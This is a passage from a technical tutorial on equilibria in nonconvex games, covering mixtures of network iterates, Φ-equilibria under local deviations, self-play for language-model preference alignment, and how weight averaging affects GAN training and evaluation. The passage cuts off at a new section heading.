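The game −(x − y)² is an example. Let S be the sum of y's strategies so far. Player x's total loss is concave in x, so it is always minimised at one of the two ends. Comparing them shows that x plays 1 exactly when σₜ is greater than 2S. If S is positive, this happens with probability e^(−2ηS), so x plays 1 less often as S grows. Player y's side is concave, so y can keep using gradient ascent.

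With 10,000 rounds and L = 4, η = 0.0025. Suppose y starts at 0 and moves 2% of the way towards x's latest strategy in each round. At first x nearly always plays 1 and y follows, as in the drift to (1, 1). As S grows, x starts to play −1 as well. Within a few hundred rounds S settles near 139, where x plays 1 and −1 with equal probability, and y then stays close to 0.

| Output after 10,000 rounds | Player x | Player y | Duality gap |
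|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of iterates | 1 or −1, about equally often | Mostly within 0.2 of 0 | about 0.04 |
| Average iterate | about 0.014 | about 0.014 | about 1.03 |

The mixture is close to the equilibrium in which x plays each endpoint with probability 1/2. The mean of the iterates from the same run is as bad as before.

### Why the oracle is the hard part

In that game the oracle only has to compare two numbers. In general it has to find the global minimum of a nonconvex function, which is the same problem that made low regret hard to achieve. This difficulty is unavoidable, because if the loss is the same function g in every round, a player with low regret must mostly play strategies where g is close to its minimum. An efficient low-regret algorithm for all nonconvex losses would therefore also be an efficient algorithm for global minimisation.

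The usual defence of the oracle assumption is empirical. Suggala and Netrapalli call it reasonable because simple methods such as stochastic gradient descent seem to find approximate global minima quickly, even for deep networks. That evidence comes mostly from fitting one network to one dataset, where a loss near zero shows that the search succeeded. In a game, the oracle has to find a single strategy that does best against all past opponents together, and the best achievable value is unknown, so the answer is hard to check.

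The required accuracy is also high, because the error α applies to the sum of the past losses, whereas training usually controls their mean. If α is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, the mean loss must be within one millionth of its minimum. The bound also grows with dimension. With D = L = 1 and a million weights, reducing it to 0.1 takes on the order of 10²⁰ rounds, so for large networks the theorem shows what is possible in principle, but the bound has no practical use.

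Even a perfect optimization oracle does not make every problem easy. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) studied a player who chooses among N unstructured strategies and can instantly find the best one in hindsight. Reaching low regret or approximating the value of a game still takes time proportional to about √N, compared with N without the oracle. This does not contradict the result for follow the perturbed leader, whose number of rounds grows only polynomially with the dimension d. Its oracle does more, because it must also handle the random linear term, which uses the geometry of the strategy set to smooth the choices.

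Sampling is an alternative to optimisation. Exponential weights, the version of Hedge for a continuous set of strategies, also has regret of order √T, but it requires sampling from a distribution with many separate peaks. Suggala and Netrapalli judged optimisation easier in practice. Their 2020 paper also made the oracle approach easier to run in parallel. If the payoff is smooth and both players use a guess of the next loss, T oracle calls give a gap of order 1/√T, in √T rounds of √T simultaneous calls each.

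The oracle remains an assumption. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) uses one for a game whose losses are nonconvex because they multiply strategies from consecutive rounds, and acknowledges that it may be computationally intractable. The paper's tractable alternative replaces the loss with a convex one around the strategies played, but this weakens the guarantee to a local one.

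### Equilibria with infinitely many strategies

Mixed equilibria always exist when the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are convex, closed and bounded, but they can be hard to find or even to write down. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, note that computing one is NP-hard in general. Their argument uses a single-player game whose mixed equilibria are the distributions over the global optima of a quadratic function. Finding even a local optimum of such a function is NP-hard.

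For the second difficulty they take a game from Samuel Karlin's 1959 book. Both players choose a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff is

    f(x, y)  =  sum over n = 0, 1, 2, … of  (1/2ⁿ) · (xⁿ − 1/(n + 1)) · (yⁿ − 1/(n + 1))

If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the mean of xⁿ is 1/(n + 1). So if either player draws a number uniformly, every term averages to zero and the other player's choice does not matter. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to draw uniformly. This is the only equilibrium, because any equilibrium distribution must give the same mean of xⁿ for every n, and those means determine the distribution. So no mixture of finitely many strategies is an exact equilibrium of this game, even though the payoff is smooth.

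An approximate equilibrium needs only a few points. Gaussian quadrature, a classical method for numerical integration, gives five weighted points between 0 and 1 that match the uniform distribution's mean of xⁿ for every n up to 9. The remaining terms of the payoff add up to at most 1/512, so if both players use this five-point mixture, the duality gap is at most 2/512, or about 0.004. An exact equilibrium requires infinite support, but a training run would not produce one anyway.

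### How many networks to keep

A mixture of T networks takes T times the storage of one. A network with 7 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes, so 10,000 saved versions occupy 140 terabytes. Playing the mixture takes no more computation than playing one network, because the player runs only the version it has drawn, but every version has to be available to load.

A random subset usually suffices. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has M possible replies. If we keep k versions drawn at random from the list, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample means, implies that with probability 1 − p no reply does better against the subset than against the full mixture by more than ε, provided that

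    k  ≥  ln(M/p) / (2ε²)

For a million replies, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.01, k is about 920 networks, or 13 terabytes, regardless of T. If the opponent is itself a network, M becomes the number of points in a fine grid over its weights, so log M, and therefore k, grows in proportion to the number of weights. The bound covers every possible opponent of that size. A few dozen versions may do well against the opponents that training can actually find, but the bound does not guarantee this.

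In a game with several decisions, the player must draw one version at the start and keep it until the end. Drawing again at every decision gives the plain average of the action probabilities, which put too much weight on the right-hand hiding place in hide-and-seek. Keeping one version for the whole game gives the average weighted by reach, without the need to calculate the weights.

### Training one network to imitate the mixture

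Distillation also avoids the storage, by training a single network to reproduce the behaviour of many. The network has to match the distribution of that behaviour. If half of player x's past strategies in −(x − y)² are 1 and half are −1, a network trained to minimise the squared distance to them learns to output their mean, 0, which brings back the Jensen gap. A network that outputs probabilities for 1 and −1, trained to maximise the likelihood of the past strategies, learns to give each a probability of 1/2.

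If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the network's behaviour differs from the mixture's by at most δ in total probability against every opponent, each player's imperfect imitation adds at most δ to the gap. The network may not stay within δ against every opponent, however, because its training data come from situations that past play reached. An opponent can steer the game towards situations that were rare in that play, where the imitation is poor.

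Poker programs have tried both approaches. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer et al., 2018) replaced CFR's tables with networks and trained one more network to imitate the average strategy. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) dropped that last network, kept the networks from all past iterations and drew the strategy from them. This removed the imitation error, and the resulting player was harder to exploit.

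Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets* that a finite mixture of generators and discriminators is enough for an approximate equilibrium in GANs. As in the sampling bound, the number needed grows with the number of weights and with 1/ε². They also showed that one larger network can contain the mixture by using part of its random noise to select which component produces the output. In their experiments, jointly training a small mixture of generators and discriminators with learned mixing weights improved some existing GANs. Such a mixture is much smaller than a record of T rounds, but it is a new game over more weights, and gradient training of that game has no better guarantee than before.

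### Self-play in language-model alignment

Storage matters most for the largest networks. Cai and colleagues point to recent work that treats aligning language models with human feedback as a two-player zero-sum game and trains them by self-play. In the simplest form, the players x and y are language models that answer the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers y's answer to x's.

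Preferences can go in circles, which is the reason for using a game. If judges prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single answer is best and no scoring of the answers reproduces the preferences. A mixed equilibrium still exists, and a model that plays it wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model.

The payoff is linear in the probabilities of complete answers, so the mixture of all past models is safe if the regrets are small. Using the mixture would mean drawing one past model at random for each whole answer. Averaging the models' next-word probabilities would not work, because it can change the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose one model begins with "I" with probability 0.9 and then always continues with "agree", and another begins with "I" with probability 0.1 and never continues that way. Drawing one of the two for each answer produces "I agree" with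 probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while averaging word by word produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Keeping hundreds of versions of a large language model available for every user is impractical, so most of this work avoids the mixture by making the final model converge. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Their algorithm needs only the current model and the reference, and its last iterate converges to an equilibrium of the penalised game. The penalty introduces a bias, so this equilibrium can lose to some model more than half of the time in the original game. For large networks, they also let the model play against a moving average of its own past weights, which takes fewer resources than the mixture of past models it replaces.

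In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) train one model against itself, which halves the number of networks in training. This is enough because the game is symmetric, with both players having the same options and the same aim. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) remove the bias by solving the penalised game, making its solution the new reference and repeating. They prove that the last iterate converges to an equilibrium of the original game. These convergence proofs assume that a model's probabilities for every answer can be set freely. Gradient steps on a network's weights do not satisfy that assumption, for the reasons given for hidden bilinear games.

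Cai and colleagues developed the method of playing the running average for payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy. With networks, this method also requires keeping every past version, because the running average is a mixture of all of them.

### Equilibria against a limited set of deviations

Since low regret is out of reach for online gradient descent on general nonconvex losses, one can ask which weaker property it does have. The answer uses a more general kind of regret. A strategy modification is a function φ that sends every strategy of a player to another allowed strategy. Given a set Φ of modifications, a player's Φ-regret is

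    Σ ℓₜ(xₜ)  −  the smallest value of Σ ℓₜ(φ(xₜ)) over all φ in Φ

Φ-regret compares the player's losses with those it would have had by applying the same modification from Φ to its strategy in every round. If Φ consists of all constant functions, each of which replaces every strategy with one fixed strategy, Φ-regret is ordinary regret.

The matching notion of equilibrium is due to Greenwald and Jafari (2003). An ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) such that neither player can lower its mean loss by more than ε by applying some φ in Φ to its own strategy. A larger Φ gives a stronger guarantee. Drawing a round t of a training run at random and playing (xₜ, yₜ) produces such an equilibrium, with ε equal to the larger of the two players' Φ-regrets divided by T. As with the mixed equilibrium, this follows from the definitions and needs no convexity.

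Cai and colleagues make Φ small enough for gradient descent by allowing only local modifications, which move every strategy by at most δ. Online gradient descent handles two of the three families they study. In the first, the player shifts every strategy by the same vector v, of length at most δ, and projects the result back onto the allowed set. In the second, the player moves every strategy a fraction λ of the way towards one fixed strategy, with λ at most δ/D, where D is the diameter of the set. They give a separate randomised algorithm for the third family, which contains all weighted averages of a finite list of local modifications.

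### What smoothness costs

Suppose each player's gradient changes by at most L times the distance that player moves. Then for any loss ℓₜ with gradient gₜ at xₜ,

    ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(φ(xₜ))  ≤  gₜ·(xₜ − φ(xₜ))  +  (L/2)‖xₜ − φ(xₜ)‖²

This is the inequality that bounded the error in step 2, with φ(xₜ) in place of the fixed strategy u. The distance from xₜ to φ(xₜ) is at most δ, whereas the distance to u could be as large as D, so the last term adds at most δ²L/2 per round. Summing over T rounds gives the lemma of Cai and colleagues that an algorithm's Φ-regret on nonconvex losses exceeds its linearised Φ-regret by at most δ²LT/2.

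We still need to bound the linearised part for online gradient descent. Step 1 already bounds it for the second family. Moving a fraction λ towards a fixed strategy u changes the linearised loss by λ times the linearised regret against u. With the usual step size, this regret is at most DG√T, and λ ≤ δ/D, so the change is at most δG√T.

For the first family, consider a player who never reaches the boundary. Each update is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηgₜ, so the gradients add up to the net movement divided by η, and

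    Σ gₜ·v  =  (x₁ − x_T₊₁)·v / η  ≤  δD/η

The same cancellation made the averages converge in the game xy. At the boundary, projection interferes, because the modified strategy no longer differs from xₜ by exactly v. Cai and colleagues show that the extra terms also cancel from one round to the next, leaving

    linearised regret  ≤  δ²/(2η)  +  δD/η  +  ηG²T/2

With a suitable step size this is at most 2G√(δ(δ + D)T). Dividing by T and adding the smoothness error δ²L/2 gives their Theorem 3. When all players run online gradient descent, the distribution of the strategies played becomes an (ε + δ²L/2)-approximate equilibrium against shifts of length δ after on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The theorem also covers games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum.

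For −(x − y)² we have G = 4, D = 2 and L = 2. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, no shift can gain more than 0.02 on average after about 134,000 rounds. The gradient bound G alone would allow a gain of up to 0.4.

### The end point (1, 1)

The local guarantee holds even at (1, 1), where gradient descent-ascent on −(x − y)² ends. Player x would gain δ² by moving δ, which equals δ²L/2 because L = 2, and player y cannot gain at all. Over the first 100 rounds, before the pair has settled, shifting left by 0.5 would have gained player x an average of 0.2 per round, within the 0.25 that the δ²L/2 term allows.

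The smoothness term in the theorem therefore cannot be reduced, and Cai and colleagues show that it is unavoidable for a wide class of algorithms. Suppose the loss is −Lx²/2 in every round, strategies lie between −1 and 1, and the algorithm starts at 0. The gradient at 0 is zero, so any method that only combines past strategies and gradients stays there, while a shift by δ would reduce the loss by δ²L/2 in each round.

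The guarantee covers only small deviations, because it rules out only gains that are large compared with δ². When δ is 2, the width of the interval, the bound δ²L/2 is 4, so the theorem allows even the largest gain in the game.

### A joint distribution, not two separate mixtures

In the mixed equilibrium at the start of this section, each player draws its strategy independently. A Φ-equilibrium instead concerns pairs of strategies from the same round, and this difference can matter. For example, if the distribution picks (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability in the game −(x − y)², player y always matches x and has nothing to gain by deviating.

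If the two players draw separately instead, they end up at opposite ends half of the time, and the mean payoff is −2. Player y can then raise it to −1.81 by moving 0.1 towards 0, a gain of 0.19 compared with δ²L/2 = 0.01. The guarantee applies only if both players use the same randomly chosen round, which opponents rarely do outside training.

Working with a distribution makes the problem tractable. In the game xy, the final pair after 100 rounds was (−1.41, −0.85), where player x could gain 0.085 by moving 0.1. Averaged over all 100 pairs, no single shift of 0.1 gains x more than 0.024. The best direction keeps changing as the pair circles, so a shift that helps x at some pairs hurts x at others.

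### Below order δ²

Cai and colleagues prove that bringing the error well below δ² is NP-hard if Φ contains every modification that moves strategies by at most δ. This holds even with one player who maximises a smooth function of d numbers between 0 and 1, for ε up to δ²/(16d²).

The proof encodes the maximum clique problem, which asks for the largest group of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every connected pair, and for each k define

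    f_k(x)  =  xᵀAx − (1 − 1/k)·(x₁ + … + x_d)²

Motzkin and Straus proved that if the largest group has ω nodes, the maximum of xᵀAx over probability vectors is 1 − 1/ω. If k is greater than ω, f_k is negative everywhere except at 0, and moving towards 0 always helps. If k is smaller than ω, some direction away from 0 increases f_k, and points near 0 are poor choices. An accurate local equilibrium for each k would show whether the player should stay near 0. The smallest k for which the player should stay there gives ω to within one, and even approximating ω this well is NP-hard.

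Gradient descent's guarantee covers shifts in a fixed direction and moves towards a fixed strategy, while the hardness theorem above allows a different move for every strategy. A second theorem narrows this difference by showing that the problem is hard even when Φ contains only moves towards a fixed strategy and one extra modification, which pulls strategies towards 0. There is still a large gap in ε. In the family of functions above, L is 2d, so gradient descent guarantees an ε of δ²L/2 = dδ², which is 16d³ times the ε at which the problem is known to be hard.

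### Which modifications an algorithm can handle

Suppose the family changes slightly, so that a player whose shift by v would leave the set stops at the boundary instead of projecting back. On a triangle, even with linear losses, which are convex, an opponent can then lead online gradient descent around the edges so that its regret grows in proportion to δT. Cai and colleagues leave open whether another efficient algorithm can do better.

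With a finite list of modifications, locality is unnecessary. In 2024 Cai and colleagues gave a randomised algorithm that works for any bounded payoffs, even if the modifications jump across the whole set. It keeps a probability for each modification and raises the probabilities of those that would have helped. In each round it starts from a fixed strategy, applies randomly chosen modifications √T times in a row, and plays a random strategy from this chain. Applying one more modification merely moves one step along the chain, so on average it changes the payoff by at most 1/√T. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret is, with probability 1 − p, at most

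    8·√( T·(ln |Φ| + ln(1/p)) )

where |Φ| is the number of modifications. For a thousand modifications and p = 0.01, a million rounds bring this down to 0.027 per round. Someone who can list the deviations that matter, for example a set of known attacks, gets a global guarantee against exactly those.

For online gradient descent, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, greatly enlarged the family. For any function h, convex or not, they consider the modification

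    φ(x)  =  the x′ that minimises  h(x′) + ½‖x′ − x‖²

A linear h gives the shifts of the first family. An h that is 0 at one strategy and infinite elsewhere gives a constant modification, which recovers ordinary regret. The proof repeats step 1, with the squared distance to the comparison strategy replaced by M(x), the minimum of the expression above. Each update lowers M by at least η times the linearised gain from φ in that round, minus the usual term η²‖gₜ‖²/2, and M can fall by at most D²/2 in total. The linearised regret is therefore at most DG√T for all functions h at once, which is the same bound as for fixed strategies.

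With nonconvex losses, the error again includes the smoothness term Lδ²/2. After order 1/ε² rounds, as before, the distribution of play is an (ε + Lδ²/2)-approximate equilibrium against every such modification that moves strategies by at most δ. Optimistic gradient descent needs only order ε^(−4/3) rounds for the shifts of the first family if all players use it and the gradients are smooth in everyone's strategies.

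*A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) measures local stability without a distribution. It uses a local form of regret, based on how far the strategies are from stationary, to measure approximate first-order equilibrium. In a simulated electricity market with one large producer and several small ones, the players' strategies changed smoothly and their costs stayed stable. However, the experiment is small, and the benchmark used for comparison is not an equilibrium.

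### Why the distribution does not give a single pair

A user who wants a single pair of networks cannot easily extract one from the distribution. Bernasconi and colleagues proved in 2026 that any algorithm that finds an approximate first-order stationary point of a general smooth payoff needs a number of payoff or gradient evaluations that is exponential in the dimension. This holds even when the required accuracy shrinks only polynomially with the dimension and the algorithm has unlimited computation between evaluations. Online gradient descent reaches its local guarantee in a number of rounds that depends on the dimension only through D, G and L. So no general and efficient procedure can turn such a distribution into a stationary pair.

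Taking the mean of the distribution does not work in general either. Cai and colleagues point to two published games, the Polar Game and Forsaken Matching Pennies, in which the last iterate of gradient descent-ascent does not converge and the average iterate is not even a stationary point.

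## Testing an averaged network when no theorem covers it

Most people who train GANs average the generator's weights, although none of the guarantees discussed so far applies to the averaged generator. It still tends to produce better pictures than the latest one, so the practical question is how to test it.

### Uniform and exponential averages

Both common methods keep one extra copy of the weights and update it after every training step. If xₜ is the weight vector after step t, the uniform average is

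    averageₜ  =  ((t − 1)/t) · averageₜ₋₁  +  (1/t) · xₜ

This is the ordinary mean x̄. The exponential moving average (EMA) replaces 1/t with a constant:

    averageₜ  =  β · averageₜ₋₁  +  (1 − β) · xₜ

An EMA with decay rate β, between 0 and 1, multiplies the weights from k steps ago by (1 − β)βᵏ, so old weights fade out. The most recent steps, in a window of 1/(1 − β) steps, make up about 63% of the average. Some papers state a half-life in training images instead of β. Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, convert a half-life of H images and a batch of b images per step into β = 0.5^(b/H). With H = 20,000 and b = 64, β is about 0.998.

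Neither formula affects training, because every gradient step starts from xₜ, not the average. Methods that feed the average back into training are different algorithms. Practitioners usually average only the generator, since they discard the discriminator after training, whereas the theorem for convex-concave games is about the averages of both players.

### The exponential average in the game xy

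The first systematic study of these methods for GANs was by Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*. They began with the game xy in continuous time. The uniform average converges to the equilibrium, but the EMA moves around it forever, in a smaller circle than the strategies themselves. For small steps of size η, its radius as a fraction of the original one is about

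    (1 − β) / √( (1 − β)² + η² )

With η = 0.1, a full cycle takes about 63 steps. Averaging with a decay rate of 0.9, which gives a window of 10 steps, leaves 71% of the radius, while a rate of 0.99 leaves 10%. The window therefore has to be long compared with the cycle.

Yazıcı and colleagues also studied more general payoffs near a local equilibrium. There the EMA converges if and only if the underlying training does, and it may converge more slowly. An EMA can therefore reduce oscillation around a solution, but it cannot converge to one that training is moving away from.

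### Image scores with and without averaging

Yazıcı and colleagues first trained GANs on points from 16 normal distributions arranged in a grid. They measured the Wasserstein distance between generated and real points, which is how far one set has to move to match the other. The mean distance over five runs was 0.042 without averaging, 0.025 with an EMA and 0.027 with a uniform average that started halfway through training. The plain generator kept losing and recovering some of the 16 clusters, while the EMA covered them more steadily.

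They then used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, and the faces of CelebA at 64 × 64. On the first three they reported two scores, both based on Inception, a network trained to classify images. The Inception score is high if the classifier is confident about each generated picture and the pictures cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) is the distance between two normal distributions, one fitted to the network's internal features for real pictures and the other to its features for generated pictures, so a lower FID is better.

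The EMA used β = 0.9999, and the uniform average started at step 100,000. The table gives means over three runs, with the Inception score first and FID second.

| Data and training setup | No averaging | EMA | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 8.14 / 16.84 | 8.89 / 12.56 | 8.74 / 16.59 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network with Wasserstein loss | 7.63 / 21.49 | 8.22 / 15.85 | 8.51 / 16.27 |
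| STL-10, standard network | 7.96 / 22.33 | 8.39 / 19.64 | 8.23 / 26.11 |
| ImageNet, standard network | 8.33 / 24.59 | 8.88 / 21.83 | 8.33 / 26.77 |

The EMA lowered FID by 2.7 to 6.3 points in all eight setups in the study. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not measure what a user would get by stopping at a step chosen in advance.

The uniform average had worse FID than no averaging on STL-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 its FID gradually worsened as it took in more steps, and an average started at the first step was unusable. Yazıcı and colleagues conjecture that the generator's weights move from one region to another and that averaging across regions gives a poor network. They did not measure the loss between the regions, but two other results fit this explanation. Replacing 1/t with 100/t, which shortens the window to about a hundredth of the run, brought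 FID on CIFAR-10 to 13.85, compared with 17.32 without averaging. On CelebA, as β approached 1, the averaged network turned the same random input into a face of a different gender or hair colour.

A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 varied the decay rate, with four runs for each value.

| Decay rate | Window in steps | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 1 | 8.09 | 18.14 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.19 | 17.82 |
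| 0.99 | 100 | 8.32 | 15.64 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 8.69 | 13.77 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9.05 | 12.91 |

The scores improve all the way to the longest window, so this experiment doesn't show where the benefit ends.

### Averaging in 2025 and 2026

Nowinowski and Krawiec trace the EMA of a GAN generator's weights to progressive growing, a 2017 method. It used a high learning rate, which made the weights fluctuate and left visible flaws in the images. Averaging the weights smoothed these out, and most leading GANs have used an EMA since.

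Much current work is on adversarial distillation. A diffusion model turns noise into an image through many small steps, and adversarial distillation uses a discriminator to train a generator that needs only one step or a few. The generator usually starts from the diffusion model's weights. *DMAD* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses EMA weights for every model it reports, and *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) uses them for its final image model. *AAD-1* (2026), which distils video models, applies an EMA, but not to the discriminator. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) trains its generator from scratch, also with an EMA.

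| Work | Decay rate or half-life | Window in steps | Steps in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Flow Models*, ImageNet | 0.9999 | 10,000 | about 600,000 |
| Yu and colleagues, ImageNet | 1 million images | about 3,800 | 570,000 |
| *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training*, images | 0.995 | 200 | 350 |
| *AAD-1*, video | 0.98 | 50 | 200 |

The averaging window ranges from less than 1% of the run to more than half of it, so a decay rate copied from another paper means little without the length of the run. In the 350-step run, the initial weights still make up 0.995³⁵⁰, or 17%, of the final average if the average started from them. That run stopped at 350 steps because quality began to degrade afterwards, even with the EMA.

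Few of these works measure what averaging contributes. *Adversarial Flow Models* states that the averaged generator beats the current one "by a large margin", without giving figures, and Yu and colleagues removed four other components in turn but not the EMA. A good score is also possible without averaging. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) distilled the text-to-image model SDXL into a one-step generator and listed no weight averaging among their training settings. Its FID was 11.03, compared with 16.11 for Yu and colleagues' one-step generator. The two methods differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the EMA.

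Cleaner ablations exist for generators that train without an opponent. In *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026), an EMA lowered FID on handwritten digits from 3.03 to 2.88. *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that an EMA helps a diffusion model trained at a constant learning rate, but no more than gradually lowering the learning rate does. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) agrees in part, reporting that lowering the learning rate greatly improved models without an EMA and, in four of five cases, made them better than models trained at a constant rate with an EMA.

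With a single fixed loss, much of the benefit of averaging seems to come from removing jitter. A game such as xy can also have cycles, which a lower learning rate does not remove. Comparing an EMA with a lower learning rate in the same adversarial run would help separate the two effects.

### Why averaging weights can work

The bound on the Jensen gap, ρ/2 times the variance of the weights being averaged, is small if those weights lie close together. An EMA reduces this variance by discounting older weights, but it then averages over less of each cycle.

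A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the weights circle a centre at a distance of 1, turning 0.01 radians per step, while the centre drifts by 0.0001 per step. The EMA lags behind the centre by the distance the centre drifts in one window.

| Window in steps | Remaining circle | Lag behind the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

A window of about 1,000 steps is best here. The uniform average lags by half of the total drift, which is 5 after 100,000 steps and keeps growing. The drift's contribution to the variance grows with the square of the window, so a window ten times as long allows a Jensen gap a hundred times as large.

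The bound is too loose to explain success in networks with millions of weights, as the earlier example with a variance of 100 showed. A more useful observation is that networks from the same run often have low loss everywhere on the straight line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested a version of this for image classifiers in 2020. They copied a partly trained network, trained both copies to the end with the data in different random orders, and measured the error along the line between the two trained networks. When they made the copies after an early phase of training, the error hardly rose along the line.

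This evidence is limited because a classifier has one fixed loss, while a generator's loss changes with the discriminator. The same weights can lie in a low-loss region against one discriminator but not another. The loss is also often high between networks from separate runs, as it is between the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the earlier example. The evidence for GANs is indirect. The EMA scores on CIFAR-10 suggest that averaging weights from about 10,000 consecutive steps is safe there, but the uniform averages suggest that averaging over hundreds of thousands of steps is not.

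### Comparing the average with the iterates

A direct test is to save, say, 20 versions of player x from within the window, hold the opponent fixed at some v, and compute

    f(average of x, v)  −  mean of f(saved versions of x, v)

For an EMA, the mean should use the same factors (1 − β)βᵏ as the average. A positive result means averaging hurt player x against v, and a negative result means it helped. The second term is the payoff of the mixture, so the result also measures how much the average loses compared with keeping all the versions.

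Whether averaging helps depends on the opponent v used in the test. Suppose x minimizes f(x, y) = yx², with y between −1 and 1, and the saved versions of x are 1 and −1. Their average, 0, always gives a payoff of 0. Against v = 1, each saved version gives 1, so averaging helps by 1. Against v = −1, each gives −1, so averaging hurts by 1. Testing against only v = 1 would be misleading. Saved opponents from different stages of training are a reasonable set to start with.

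A good averaged network can fail this test if its batch normalisation statistics are wrong. Batch normalisation, which many networks use, rescales internal signals with stored means and variances. Those values were computed with the unaveraged weights, so the user needs to recompute them by running some training data through the averaged network.

### Training a fresh opponent

The opponent that matters most is one trained against the average itself. Freeze the averaged player x̄, start a new player y from random weights, and train it until its payoff stops rising. Call the result v. Comparing it with the payoffs during the original run splits into two parts:

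    f(x̄, v) − mean f(xₜ, yₜ)  =  [ f(x̄, v) − mean f(xₜ, v) ]  +  [ mean f(xₜ, v) − mean f(xₜ, yₜ) ]

The first bracket measures the damage from averaging, and the second is player y's regret per round against v. If the first is large, a shorter window or a small mixture may help. If the second is large, player y was too weak an opponent during the run, and no choice of average will fix that.

For a GAN with the payoff from the first section, a natural reference value is 2 · log(1/2), or about −1.39. This is the best payoff any discriminator could get if the generator reproduced the real data exactly, and it would get it by answering 1/2 every time. A fresh discriminator that reaches −1.1 on pictures it has not trained on has found a real difference between the generated and real data. The pictures must be new because a discriminator can memorise its training set.

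Li and colleagues provide evidence that the discriminator from the run is unreliable for evaluating the generator. Their discriminator passes each picture through a frozen pretrained network, then applies a random mixing to the features that is normally fixed for the whole run. At six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 30,000, its average score was about 5 higher for real pictures than for generated ones. When they redrew only the random mixing, the difference fell to about 0. FID also got worse late in training, while the difference with the original mixing stayed high and nearly constant.

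That experiment did not retrain the discriminator, so it shows only that the discriminator's judgement was tied to one mixing. A second experiment trained simple linear classifiers from scratch on the mixed features. They separated real from generated pictures more easily under a new mixing than under the one used in training. The generator had apparently learned to make its flaws hard to detect for the particular discriminator it was trained against. These experiments tested ordinary generators, but an averaged generator from the same run could have the same weakness.

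Testing only player x's strategy can miss a failure in player y's. After the drift to (1, 1) in the game −(x − y)², a fresh player y cannot improve against x = 1, but a fresh player x trained against y = 1 moves to −1 from almost any starting point. It fails to move only if it starts at the old strategy, x = 1, so a fresh opponent should start somewhere else.

Someone who only wants a generator can skip this second test, because the discriminator's quality does not matter after training. A claim of approximate equilibrium needs both tests, because the difference between the two fresh opponents' payoffs estimates the duality gap. As with regret, searching for better opponents can show that the gap is large but not that it is small. A small estimate is more credible if the search uses several random starts and about as much training as the original run.

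### Trying several windows

Yazıcı and colleagues point out that a single run can maintain several EMAs with different decay rates, since none of them affects training. Five averages of a network with 7 billion weights take 140 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. A 16-bit format would save memory but is risky. The common bfloat16 format rounds away changes below about 0.4% of a weight, and with β = 0.9999 each update is only 0.01% of the distance to the current weights, so most of the averaged weights would never change.

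If the loss improves with longer windows and then worsens, the best window balances the oscillation against the drift. If the loss improves up to the longest window, as in the decay-rate experiment on CIFAR-10, longer ones are worth trying. If every window gives a higher loss than the latest weights, the line between the iterates probably crosses a region of high loss. The user should choose the window on one set of data and report the result on another, because picking the best of many noisy scores overstates performance.

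### What an image score measures

A good FID shows that the generated pictures resemble the real ones in the mean and covariance of one fixed network's features, but the two distributions can still differ in other ways. An equilibrium requires that no other discriminator can do better against the generator, which FID doesn't test because it uses only that one network. FID also doesn't measure whether a different generator would do better against the current discriminator, which is the other half of the duality gap.

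Different measures of image quality can disagree widely. Nowinowski and Krawiec compared two face generators with FIDs of 3.90 and 3.15. On random-FID, which uses an untrained network for the features, they scored 79.3 and 14.1. In an ablation by Yu and colleagues, one variant had a better FID on SDXL than the full method, 13.85 against 14.47, but a clearly worse FID on small patches, 26.03 against 19.88. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) cites earlier findings that a discriminator pretrained on ImageNet lowers FID without improving the pictures in human studies, because the Inception network used to compute FID was also trained on ImageNet.

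The pictures may still be poor after a real improvement in FID. Yazıcı and colleagues found that the EMA improved both scores on STL-10 and ImageNet, but most of the pictures were unrecognisable with or without it. They suggest that averaging brought the generator closer to a poor local solution.

An equilibrium also does not guarantee a good score. A linear discriminator, for example, can only compare the mean of the generated data with the mean of the real data. A generator with the right mean and a discriminator that is zero everywhere therefore form an equilibrium, even if every generated picture is the same grey blur.

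## Choosing another goal or another algorithm

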